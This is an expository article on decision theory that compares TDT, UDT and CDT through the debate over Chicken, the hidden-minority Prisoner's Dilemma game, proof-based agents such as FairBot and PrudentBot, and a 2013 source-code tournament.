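In reply to the critic's question, a defender of TDT said that two TDT agents who know they run the same procedure both swerve, because otherwise both would crash. Against anyone else, the defender said, a TDT agent does what a CDT agent would do. Another participant asked whether some other equilibrium gave higher payoffs. The critic then said that the defender had supplied a game in which CDT does better than TDT.

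The two sides had different payoffs in mind. The defender used Wikipedia's version, in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1, a crash −10, and mutual swerving 0. The critic had raised the value of a win to 2 and left the rest alone:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

With this change, a win and a loss add up to 1, so two drivers who met repeatedly would do best by taking turns to win. With Wikipedia's payoffs, a win and a loss add up to 0, so no shared plan beats both swerving every time.

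The critic claimed that the mixed equilibrium of this game is better for the players than mutual swerving. Suppose the opponent goes straight with probability *p*. Swerving then earns −*p* on average, and going straight earns 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p*. A driver will randomise only if the two are equal, so *p* must be 2/11. Each driver then averages −2/11, or about −0.18, which is worse than the 0 they would each get if both swerved. So the critic's claim is false. It would be false whatever the penalty for crashing, because in a mixed equilibrium each driver does exactly as well as by always swerving, and swerving never earns more than 0.

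TDT agents can in fact do slightly better than 0. Suppose each copy has a private source of randomness, such as a coin that the other can't see. The procedure can then return a probability instead of a move, and both copies go straight with the same probability *p*, independently of each other. Each copy averages

$$2p(1-p)-(1-p)p-10p^2 = p-11p^2$$

This is largest at *p* = 1/22, where each copy averages 1/44, or about 0.02. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for this way of choosing, in which people who know they reason alike pick the strategy that is best if they all follow it.

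In any symmetric game, the best common mixture can't be worse than a symmetric equilibrium. Both players use the same mixture in a symmetric equilibrium, so the TDT agent already considers that mixture and picks another only if it gives a higher payoff.

The 1/22 mixture isn't an equilibrium. Against a driver who goes straight with probability 1/22, swerving averages −1/22 and going straight averages 2 − 12/22, or about 1.45. If a CDT agent expected its opponent to play this mixture, it would go straight every time, and two CDT copies with that expectation would crash. TDT copies keep to 1/22 because each treats any increase in its own probability of going straight as an increase in the other's too.

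The critic had a better case in the asymmetric equilibria. Two CDT agents who had settled into an arrangement where one goes straight and the other swerves would earn 1 between them, 22 times the 1/22 that two TDT copies earn between them by randomising. But the agents need a way to determine which one goes straight. One participant suggested the digits of pi as a shared source of random numbers. That isn't enough for exact copies, whether CDT or TDT, because they will respond to the same digit in the same way, so they need inputs that differ.

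If the drivers could exchange messages, they could create a difference between themselves by each flipping a coin *n* times and reading the results as a binary number. The one with the larger number would go straight. They would tie with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, in which case both could swerve. One-shot Chicken doesn't allow messages, but it could give each driver a label.

### Labels and UDT 1.1

Suppose one car has the number 1 painted on it and the other has 2, and each agent sees its own number. To use this difference well, the shared program has to choose its responses to both numbers together. Dai's February 2010 revision of UDT, UDT 1.1, does this.

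In McAllister's notation, the original version, UDT1, receives an input *X* and gives each possible output *Y* the score

$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

where *M* is the probability of history *E* if the algorithm returns *Y* on input *X*. The agent in car 1 scores "straight" and "swerve" for input 1. Both scores depend on what the same program returns on input 2, which the agent hasn't considered. The agent in car 2 has the same difficulty in reverse. If each assumes that the other will match its move, they never consider moving differently.

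UDT 1.1 scores whole policies before it looks at the label. There are four policies without randomness.

| Policy | Car 1 earns | Car 2 earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both swerve** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1 goes straight, 2 swerves** | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| **1 swerves, 2 goes straight** | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| **Both go straight** | −10 | −10 | −10 |

An agent that considers itself equally likely to be in either car chooses one of the two policies that tie with an average of 1/2. Both copies run the same code, so any fixed tie-breaking rule gives them the same policy. Each copy then reads its number, and the two make different moves. With labels, agents using UDT 1.1 therefore earn as much as they would in an asymmetric equilibrium. The agent that has to swerve loses 1, whereas it would have received 0 if both had swerved, but it has no reason to deviate because going straight would now cause a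 crash.

In a later discussion, one participant defended UDT1 by pointing out that it also solves such problems if its mathematical intuition predicts that the copies will take different roles. Another called this cheating, because the agent's designer would have built the answer into the intuition.

UDT1 can also have trouble when there is only one sensible outcome. An experimenter puts Alice and Bob in separate rooms and tells each of them which of two buttons to press. Their instructions may or may not match. If both obey, each gets $500. If only one obeys, each gets $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Obeying pays more whatever the other does, so a CDT agent obeys. If Alice and Bob both run a proof-based version of UDT1 and their instructions differ, the payoff of each act also depends on what the program returns on the other instruction, so there may be no proof of that payoff.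 A proof-based UDT 1.1 agent can prove that the policy "obey" pays $500, so the game is a problem for UDT1 rather than for updatelessness in general.

CDT doesn't do better than the updateless agent in Chicken between copies once the updateless agent can randomise and use labels. Playing against an opponent that has committed to going straight is a separate problem.

### A hidden minority

Dai had announced a better candidate 15 months before the November claim. On 19 August 2009, six days after he published UDT, he wrote that he had found "a simple example where TDT clearly loses and CDT clearly wins". The example became known as 2TDT-1CDT.

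In Dai's game, a host builds two TDT agents that can't change their own code and invites a contestant to submit a third agent. The host's agents read the submitted agent's code. The host then picks two of the three agents at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player learns which agent it is facing. Dai's payoffs differed slightly from the standard ones, but the result is the same with either.

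Suppose the contestant submits a CDT agent, which will defect. If the host picks one of the TDT agents, its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT agent or the CDT agent. If the TDT agents cooperate, each averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If they defect, each gets 1. So they cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 5 when it plays. If the contestant had submitted a third TDT agent instead, all three would have cooperated and the contestant's agent would have earned 3.

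So the contestant should submit CDT, whichever theory they believe in. Dai also concluded that a TDT agent that had to play in person, but could rewrite itself first, would choose to become an agent that defects. TDT would therefore recommend its own replacement.

Later versions replace the three agents with a large population, mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, who meet in random pairs. The agents can't tell the two kinds apart, but they know how common each is. Let *e* be the share of CDT agents. If the UDT agents cooperate, they earn 3 when they meet each other and 0 when they meet a CDT agent, so they average 3(1 − *e*). If they defect, everyone gets 1. Cooperation is better when 3(1 − *e*) exceeds 1, so UDT agents cooperate as long as CDT agents make up less than two thirds of the population. In that range, a CDT agent averages 5(1 − *e*) + *e*.

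| Share of CDT agents | UDT agents average | CDT agents average |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| **25%** | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| **50%** | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| **65%** | 1.05 | 2.40 |
| **70%** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two-thirds threshold applies only if UDT agents don't randomise. If they can randomise, they always cooperate until CDT agents make up half the population, then cooperate less often as that share grows, and stop when it reaches three quarters. CDT agents earn more than UDT agents as long as UDT agents sometimes cooperate.

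Slepnev turned the puzzle into a direct comparison by replacing one TDT agent with a CDT agent. In the example, two universes each have a large population of TDT agents. Alice, born in the first, is also a TDT agent. Bob, born in the second, is a CDT agent because of a random mutation. Both look like everyone else, and both play many Prisoner's Dilemmas with neighbours who can't see their code. Alice earns 3 a game and Bob earns 5.

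CDT earns strictly more than UDT in this fully specified situation, both by replacement and in the population average. UDT wins only by pairs, because agents in an all-CDT population earn 1 each. So the November claim was wrong if "the same situation" includes games in which players can't read each other's code.

If the players can read each other's code, the result reverses. UDT agents cooperate with each other and defect against CDT agents. With 1% CDT agents, a UDT agent averages 3 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 = 2.98, and a CDT agent gets 1 against every opponent. If UDT agents always recognise each other but miss some CDT agents and cooperate with them, the CDT agents still lose their lead once UDT agents recognise them just over half the time.

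### Replies to the hidden minority

Yudkowsky first replied, in 2009, that the game lay outside the problems he had designed TDT for. He had claimed that a TDT agent would never want to replace itself when its payoff depended only on its decisions and not on the algorithm behind them. In Dai's game, the host's agents respond to how the submitted agent's decision is connected to theirs. If a TDT agent in the third place defected, the other two would defect as well, whereas they still cooperate if a CDT agent defects there. The two submissions therefore face different payoff tables.

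He also suggested that the TDT agents could punish the contestant. They could resolve to defect if the submission was a CDT agent, which would then get 1 instead of 5. A contestant who foresaw this would submit a TDT agent and get 3. Carrying out the threat would lower each TDT agent's score per game from 1.5 to 1. Dai replied that the game then had at least two equilibria, and asked what would select between them. Yudkowsky agreed that his theory couldn't yet determine whose decision comes first when each side is trying to influence the other in this way.

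Slepnev told the story of Alice and Bob in response to the same suggestion. A random mutation, unlike a contestant, doesn't respond to incentives. When nobody can identify the mutants, the population can punish them only by defecting against everyone, which would cut the UDT agents' payoff from 2.97 to 1 and wouldn't prevent the next mutation. Slepnev asked what would keep the number of Bobs small, since they do better than their neighbours. Cooperation alone wouldn't, because if agents who earn more have more children, the CDT share grows until the UDT agents stop cooperating.

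In a later discussion of the population game, another participant combined these points. If CDT agents appear by chance, UDT agents can treat them like rocks, as a fixed part of the world. The UDT agents then cooperate even though the CDT agents benefit without cooperating, because defecting would leave the UDT agents with 1 each. But if someone created the CDT agents because UDT agents would tolerate them, UDT agents have a reason to defect. The situation then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. So the best policy depends on how the CDT minority arose, which the description of the game leaves out.

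Yudkowsky also compared the CDT agent to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. He argued that TDT agents will keep cooperating if the chance of facing the cardboard is small enough, so the cardboard will sometimes win, but that doesn't make it more rational than they are. He was wary of this argument because a piece of cardboard that says to take only the opaque box also beats CDT in Newcomb's problem. He responded by asking who wrote on the cardboard. A contestant who chooses "D" because of how TDT agents will respond is already reasoning about their response, and the TDT agents can take that reasoning into account.

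Dai replied that a TDT agent who rewrote itself as a CDT agent would look exactly like one that had started out that way, so its opponents couldn't treat the two differently. Another participant objected that opponents could still infer that an agent with this code had probably chosen the disguise, and that the disguise would become less effective as more agents adopted it. Dai responded by supposing that most CDT agents in the game were known to have started as CDT agents, which would make the disguise convincing.

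Participants brought the puzzle to a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an open problem, and Dai still listed it among the puzzles about UDT in 2023. One reader replied that the CDT agents do well because other agents are wrong about their code. The reader argued that being able to trick people is useful under any decision theory, so this wasn't a problem for UDT in particular.

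Dai correctly answered that nobody is being tricked, since everyone knows that the population contains CDT agents and gives the right probability to meeting one. With 1% CDT agents, a UDT agent expects to average 2.97 and does. The CDT agents do benefit from their opponents' ignorance, as the calculation with readable code shows, but those opponents have no false beliefs. A theory of choice under uncertainty has to cover cases in which an agent doesn't know whom it is facing.

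Dai cared about the example because it undermines one of the main arguments for UDT. CDT agents who expect to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite themselves to be more like UDT agents, which suggests that UDT is an improvement by CDT's own standards. But a CDT agent among UDT agents in the hidden-minority game would not rewrite itself this way, because becoming a UDT agent would lower its average from 4.96 to about 2.97.

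The same reader then called the scenario contrived, because it would fail if UDT agents could secretly change their own code. Dai disagreed, arguing that a UDT agent would decide against turning itself into a CDT agent because it would conclude that if it switched, the other UDT agents would too, leaving everyone with 1.

A third objection was that the CDT agent wins because it is different from the rest, not because it uses CDT. A single UDT agent with slightly different code might also defect if its choice was independent of the others'. Dai replied that most people hoped UDT agents would cooperate despite such differences. Otherwise the claim that UDT agents cooperate would matter little in practice, since real agents would rarely have identical code.

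The reader responded by separating two grounds for cooperation. Agents can cooperate because they are in symmetrical positions and reason alike, or because each has read the other's code and knows how it will respond. Symmetry doesn't require agents to identify their opponents, but small differences between them may destroy it. Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate despite large differences. In the hidden-minority game, the UDT agents can rely only on symmetry, so even their payoff of 2.97 is uncertain unless they are nearly identical.

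### Three players who can read code

Readable code removes the minority's advantage when agents play in pairs, but not always when they play in threes. *Decision Theory Paradox* (2011) describes a tournament in which a host repeatedly picks three agents at random, wipes their memories and gives them each other's source code. An agent that cooperates gives 3 children to each of the other two and none to itself, while an agent that defects gives itself 2. Each agent wants only to maximise its own number of children, and CDT agents always defect.

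TDT agents work out what happens if all the TDT agents in the group make the same choice. Three TDT agents cooperate and get 6 each, because defecting would give them 2 each. Two TDT agents grouped with a defector also cooperate, even though they know which player is exploiting them, because cooperating gives them 3 each and defecting would give them 2.

| Group | Each TDT agent gets | Each defector gets |
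|---|---|---|
| **Three TDT agents** | 6 | |
| **Two TDT agents, one defector** | 3 | 8 |
| **One TDT agent, two defectors** | 2 | 2 |
| **Three defectors** | | 2 |

In a large population where a share *p* are TDT agents, these numbers give a TDT agent an average of 2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² children and a defector 2 + 6*p*². Defectors multiply faster when *p* is above 1/2 and TDT agents multiply faster when it is below, so the population settles at half and half. Everyone then averages 3.5 children, compared with 6 in a population of TDT agents alone. If defecting instead gives an agent 200 children and cooperating gives each of the others 201, defectors end up outnumbering TDT agents by 100 to 1.

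A third program, CliqueBot, does better than either. It cooperates only if both of the other players are CliqueBots, in which case it earns 6 instead of 2. Otherwise it earns as much as a defector. CliqueBots eventually take over, whatever the initial mixture of the three types.

Several readers replied that the TDT agents hadn't lost, because each had maximised its own number of children, as it was told to. Maximising its share of the population, or its number of descendants many generations later, is a different goal. The post's author confirmed that this was the intended solution. If TDT agents cared about all their descendants, they would refuse to cooperate in any group with a defector. In a group with two TDT agents, each of the two would have one fewer child, but TDT agents would always multiply faster than defectors, and their share of the population would rise towards 100%.

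This reply explains the population result, but it doesn't remove CDT's advantage in a single group. When the other two players are TDT agents, a third TDT agent gets 6 children and a CDT agent gets 8, counted in the children that both of them want. The TDT agent can't get 8 by defecting, because the other two run the same computation and would defect too. CDT does worse when the other players are one TDT agent and one defector, where a TDT agent gets 3 and a CDT agent gets 2. Still, with readable code and more than two players, comparison by replacement can favour CDT even if nobody builds an opponent to reward it. Yudkowsky's answer to Dai's game, that the two agents face different payoff tables, could also be given here.

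A commenter used programs like CliqueBot to argue that no strategy can do best against every set of opponents. If the members of two cliques, A and B, cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, a program has to be a copy of A to get cooperation from A, and B will then defect against it. The commenter also described an opponent against which no program is best. It draws a random number and cooperates only if the largest integer in the other program's source code is greater than that number, so a program can always improve its chances by including a larger integer. These opponents respond to a program's text, so the games aren't extensional.

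Other readers questioned the post's opening premise, that TDT agents who can read each other's code cooperate in the ordinary two-player game. One asked when anyone had proved this. Another doubted it was true in general, because nobody had specified TDT precisely enough. Exact copies in symmetrical positions would cooperate, but that was only Hofstadter's superrationality. Agents in unequal positions might bargain for something other than mutual cooperation.

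The critic had raised the same difficulty in 2010 by asking what two TDT agents would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma if one player's payoffs were changed by a tiny amount. The defender said the agents would still cooperate, and would ignore any change too small to alter a CDT agent's strategy. The critic asked why TDT should consult CDT about this, and whether the defender was making up the rules as the discussion went on.

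## Proof-searching agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2011 to 2014

TDT was only a verbal description, so nobody could determine what two TDT agents would do when their payoffs were unequal. Between 2011 and 2014, several people in the same online community replaced such descriptions with exact definitions. They wrote an updateless agent, a causal agent and several special-purpose programs in the same setting, where each program acts on what it can prove about the others. They could then prove which programs would cooperate with which others.

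### An updateless agent without a length limit

Slepnev's agent of August 2010 checked every proof up to a fixed length. That limit was arbitrary, and nothing in the world program indicated how large it should be. Removing it wouldn't work, because no program can finish checking infinitely many proofs. Without a limit, the agent would have to act on the first suitable proofs it found, and those could be spurious.

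Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, avoided choosing a limit by giving the agent and the world access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program ever stops. No real computer can do this, but the oracle makes the theory simpler. A program that lists every proof in PA and stops if it reaches a proof of *P* will stop if and only if *P* is provable, so the oracle can determine whether any sentence has a proof of any length.

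The new agent has three steps.

1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some act, take that act immediately.
2. For each act, find a payoff that PA proves the act would yield. If some act has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the act with the largest payoff.

Step 1 is now known as the chicken rule, from Slepnev's phrase "play chicken with the universe". Nesov had worked it out that April. The rule is meant to guarantee that some proofs don't exist. The agent never has to follow this perverse-looking rule if PA proves only truths.

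In Newcomb's problem, PA proves from the world's code that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. Suppose PA also proved, spuriously, that one-boxing yields $42. The two payoffs contradict each other, so PA would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, there is no spurious proof. Each act has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box. The same argument rules out the spurious proof about the $5 and $10 bills.

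This argument can't be carried out in PA, because it assumes that PA is sound. PA also can't prove which act the agent takes. If PA proved that the agent takes one box, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take two, so the agent would take two.

Readers suggested other ways to exclude spurious proofs. One was to reject a proof of "if I do this, I get that" when there is a shorter proof that the agent doesn't do this. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by rigging the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Another suggestion was to assume a tiny chance that a random program replaces the agent, so that no act is impossible. But in Newcomb's problem the prediction and the choice are separate runs of the agent. If random programs replace them independently, a random choice is no evidence about the prediction, and the agent has no reason to take one box. Slepnev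 thought it unrealistic to assume that copies of an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma would always be replaced together.

Slepnev thought the new model was adequate for the Prisoner's Dilemma when both players had the same algorithm and the same payoffs. The case with different algorithms seemed moderately difficult, and he and Nesov had "no foothold at all" on the case with different payoffs.

Nisan worked through the symmetric case in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) and in later comments on that post. Nisan's agent first applies the chicken rule, then cooperates if PA proves that cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting, and otherwise defects. Two such agents cooperate. The argument for the standard payoffs is as follows.

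1. Suppose player A cooperates. Then, leaving aside the possibility that PA is inconsistent, PA proves that A would get one payoff for cooperating and a smaller one for defecting.
2. Cooperating can pay only 3 or 0, and defecting can pay only 5 or 1. The chicken rule excludes proofs of impossible payoffs, so the two payoffs must be 3 and 1.
3. A gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting only if B's move matches A's. So PA proves that the moves match.
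4. It follows that PA also proves that B would get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so B cooperates too.
5. The same reasoning applies with A and B swapped. Each cooperates if the other does, so their moves match.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5, so it proves that the moves match. Both players therefore cooperate and earn 3.

Nisan dealt with the inconsistent cases separately. The two agents follow the same rule, so they make the same move even in those cases, and PA can prove that they match without proving its own consistency. This avoids the obstacle that blocked the Löb argument for utility-maximising agents in 2010. Nisan's first proof used Löb's theorem, and Slepnev suggested that the theorem shouldn't be necessary. Nisan also proved the result with the names of the two moves swapped, so cooperation doesn't depend on which move the agent makes by default.

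### Causal decision theory as a program

Comparing CDT with these agents required writing CDT as a program too. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire did this in a series of posts that began with *Decision Theories* (2012). He imagined a tournament in which pairs of programs play various games, and each program can read the code of its opponent and of the game.

1. Put each possible pair of moves into the game's code in place of the two programs' outputs, and read off the payoffs.
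2. Try to deduce the opponent's move from its code.
3. If that succeeds, play the best reply to that move. If it fails, play a Nash equilibrium strategy.

The program never reasons about what would follow from a given output of its own, so spurious proofs can't mislead it. It also makes good use of the opponent's code. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, it plays paper against a program that always plays rock. In step 3 it treats the opponent's move as fixed, even if the opponent chose that move by analysing this program's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defects in both branches of step 3.

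The series also gave TDT an exact form, which the critic of 2010 had asked for. The TDT program considers some simple programs, including one that always defects and one that copies whatever move it can prove its opponent will make. It deduces how the opponent would respond to each and picks the one that would earn the most. Then it checks whether the opponent would respond to the TDT program in the same way. If so, it makes that simple program's move. Otherwise, it plays an equilibrium strategy. Against an unconditional cooperator, always defecting earns the most, so the TDT program defects and gets 5. Against a copy of itself, the copying program earns the most, the check succeeds by Löb's theorem, and both cooperate.

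*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) describes the causal agent differently, as a UDT agent without a correlator. The correlator is a module that looks for proofs that two pieces of code return the same result. Both agents have a simulator, which runs other pieces of code for a limited number of steps, and an executive, which uses the other modules to work out the payoff of each act and chooses the best.

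Without a correlator, a CDT agent facing its own copy can only try to simulate it. The copy would simulate the agent in turn, so the agent runs out of steps before it gets an answer, no matter how many it has. It then treats the copy's move as unknown and defects. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

Slepnev asked what this agent does when the world program calls it twice. The post's author replied that if both calls are to the same function, even a CDT agent controls both, so it cooperates and takes one box. The usual CDT result requires the world to contain a second function with identical code but a different name. In the version they settled on, a CDT agent assigns a fixed probability distribution to the output of every computation it can't simulate, except its own, and maximises expected utility.

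That final version matches the standard definition of CDT better than the modules do. A CDT agent defects against its copy even when it is certain that the copy will make the same move, whereas the modules suggest that it defects out of ignorance and that a correlator would fix this. LaVictoire's program shows the standard behavior more clearly, because it defects even if it deduces its opponent's move.

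### Provability logic

The most thorough work in this setting came out of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in April 2013. Six participants, including Barasz, Christiano, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, wrote it up as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They described their programs in provability logic, which adds one symbol, the box, to ordinary logic. As before, □*P* means "PA proves *P*". The symbol ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means "PA is consistent".

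In this logic each program is a single formula. Write *X*(*Y*) for "*X* cooperates with *Y*". A program that cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it is then

$$\mathrm{FB}(X)\leftrightarrow \Box\, X(\mathrm{FB})$$

The definition is circular when the opponent is a program of the same kind, because each program's move depends on the other's. It still has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, by the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, which applies because every mention of a move is inside a box. Without the box, there could be more than one solution. For example, if each of two programs simply did whatever the other did, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy the rule.

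We can find that solution by calculating truth values at numbered levels, starting from 0. A sentence □*P* is true at a level if *P* is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every sentence that starts with a box is true there. A program's move at each level depends only on lower levels, so we can work out the moves from level 0 upwards. Eventually each program's move stops changing, and if PA is sound, that is the move it actually makes. This method is a simple case of Kripke semantics. Two of the paper's authors wrote a computer program that does these calculations and used it to check the results.

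The proofs in this framework can be of any length, so the agents are idealised. Barasz and colleagues say that versions with bounded proof searches behave the same way if the bounds are large enough. The halting-oracle agent also fits into the framework, and *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) is a tutorial on translating that agent into formulas.

### FairBot and PrudentBot

The paper's four main programs are:

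- CooperateBot, which always cooperates.
- DefectBot, which always defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is what a CDT program does.
- FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.
- PrudentBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and a slightly stronger theory proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

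The stronger theory is PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. As a formula, PrudentBot is

$$\mathrm{PB}(X)\leftrightarrow \Box\, X(\mathrm{PB})\ \wedge\ \Box\,(\neg\Box\bot\to\neg X(\mathrm{DB}))$$

A program is unexploitable if no opponent defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable if PA is sound, because each cooperates only after proving that its opponent does. Cooperation is robust if it doesn't require the two programs to have identical source code.

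Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If PA proves *A*, the second FairBot cooperates, so □*A* → *B*. Likewise, □*B* → *A*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" contains a proof of each, so □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *A* ∧ *B*. Both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

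Like the matching programs of 2010, the two FairBots don't need the same code or proof system. They can even use theories that contradict each other, such as one that proves PA is consistent and another that proves it is inconsistent. They still cooperate, because both theories include everything the argument requires.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this with its second test, which requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so no such proof exists, and PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

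The levels give all the results. Each row of this table shows the move of the program named first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Every higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **FairBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C |
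| **PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C |

The table also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. At level 0, both FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with DefectBot, because everything is provable there. PA therefore can't prove that either program defects against DefectBot. Such a proof would have to rule out a false proof that DefectBot cooperates, which amounts to PA proving its own consistency. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent. That axiom is false at level 0, so only the other levels matter for proofs in PA+1, and at all of them both programs defect against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, it would defect against itself.

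With the standard payoffs, the programs earn the following.

| Earnings of | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot (CDT) | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot (CDT)** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot earns at least as much as DefectBot in every column and 2 more in the last two. No program could earn more than PrudentBot does against any of these four opponents, because FairBot and PrudentBot never cooperate with a defector. Unlike the matching program of 2010, PrudentBot earns as much as CDT against an unconditional cooperator.

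PrudentBot needs some test like its check of how the opponent treats DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues show that a program in their class can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how its opponent treats it. If PA proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA can prove that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the program can't distinguish the two opponents.

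The paper argues that it is right to defect against CooperateBot, using a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated and made its host much sicker, but it didn't, so the payoffs can be arranged to form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally. Even so, nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

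### Why no program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot does as well as possible against the other programs in the table, but not in general if opponents can respond to its exact text. The programs in this paper can't do that because they are modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how its opponent behaves towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. It therefore treats two opponents the same if they provably behave alike, even if their code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

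No program does best against both DefectBot and TrollBot, a modal agent that cooperates with a program if and only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. To get the maximum of 1 from DefectBot, a program has to defect against it. TrollBot then defects too, so the program gets at most 1 from TrollBot. A program that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot does better against TrollBot. It cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, so TrollBot cooperates with it. TrollBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so the program defects against TrollBot and gets 5.

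Barasz and colleagues also state a general version of this result. If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. DefectBot and PrudentBot behave differently towards FairBot, so the result applies to them. An opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other program defects against FairBot will cooperate with DefectBot, which gets 5, and defect against PrudentBot, which gets 1. Replacing PrudentBot with DefectBot, the causal program, therefore earns more in this two-player game with readable code, and the opponent responds only to behaviour.

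The opponent's move depends on what the program would do in a different game, so this game is fair only in the wider sense used for updateless theories. An updateless agent can take this into account. If it knew it would meet only this opponent, it would adopt a policy of defecting against FairBot and get 5. Similarly, an agent that cooperates with DefectBot loses 1 each time they meet but can gain 4 from each TrollBot. This policy raises its total score if there is more than one TrollBot for every four DefectBots. PrudentBot can't make this adjustment because its rule is fixed.

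The paper describes two further obstacles to defining a best modal agent. One involves JustBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program outside the modal class could exploit JustBot by cooperating only with opponents whose source code matches FairBot's. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents cannot distinguish JustBot from FairBot. Under a definition that considers only modal opponents, JustBot would therefore rank as high as FairBot, even though it can be exploited.

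The other obstacle is WaitFairBot, a family of slow versions of FairBot that look for proofs in stronger and stronger theories. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with any member that is slow enough, and both sides then get 1. CooperateBot gets 3 against every member.

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" suggests that PrudentBot might still be good enough in practice, because one would expect to meet programs that ignore their opponents and programs that try to predict them, but not a TrollBot. The paper offers no way to make that argument precise.

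### How far these programs are updateless

FairBot and PrudentBot are hand-built strategies for one game. Neither has a utility function or receives the payoffs as input. If we raised the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 4 and left the others alone, two PrudentBots would still cooperate and get 3 each. A proof-based UDT agent facing its copy would prove that defecting yields 4 and defect. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, where UDT would defect, which is a clearer sign that FairBot isn't maximising anything.

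PrudentBot's behavior is closer to UDT's. An updateless agent choosing how to respond to each of the four programs in the payoff table would make the same moves. But PrudentBot's designers made that choice for it. They compared the possible outcomes, decided that a good program should exploit CooperateBot, and wrote a rule with that effect.

An actual UDT agent can even do worse. The halting-oracle agent follows the chicken rule, which protects it from spurious proofs but also prevents PA from proving what it will do. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so it defects against the halting-oracle agent, which can then get at most 1. PrudentBot gets 3 against FairBot.

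The payoff table shows that a program can earn more than a causal one without being exploitable and without needing an opponent with identical code, but not that a general-purpose updateless agent would do the same. Barasz and colleagues answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and they pointed to the artificial assumption that the agents exchange source code with perfect reliability. They also noted that in games with several reasonable outcomes, programs like FairBot only replace the original game with a bargaining problem.

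### The 2013 tournament

In July 2013 members of the same online community tried the game with real programs. Entrants wrote functions in the programming language Scheme, and each function received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return a move. Every program played one round against each of the others, and the entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin. Alex Mennen, the organiser, reported the outcome in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013).

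The tournament had 21 entries, and the top three ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. A reader later ran it another 100 times and averaged the scores, which changed the rankings.

| Entrant | What the program did | Score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| **rpglover64** | Chose at random with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
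| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Chose at random with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| **selbram** | Simulated its opponent, and defected in every round | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Quinn** | Cooperated with CooperateBots, and otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
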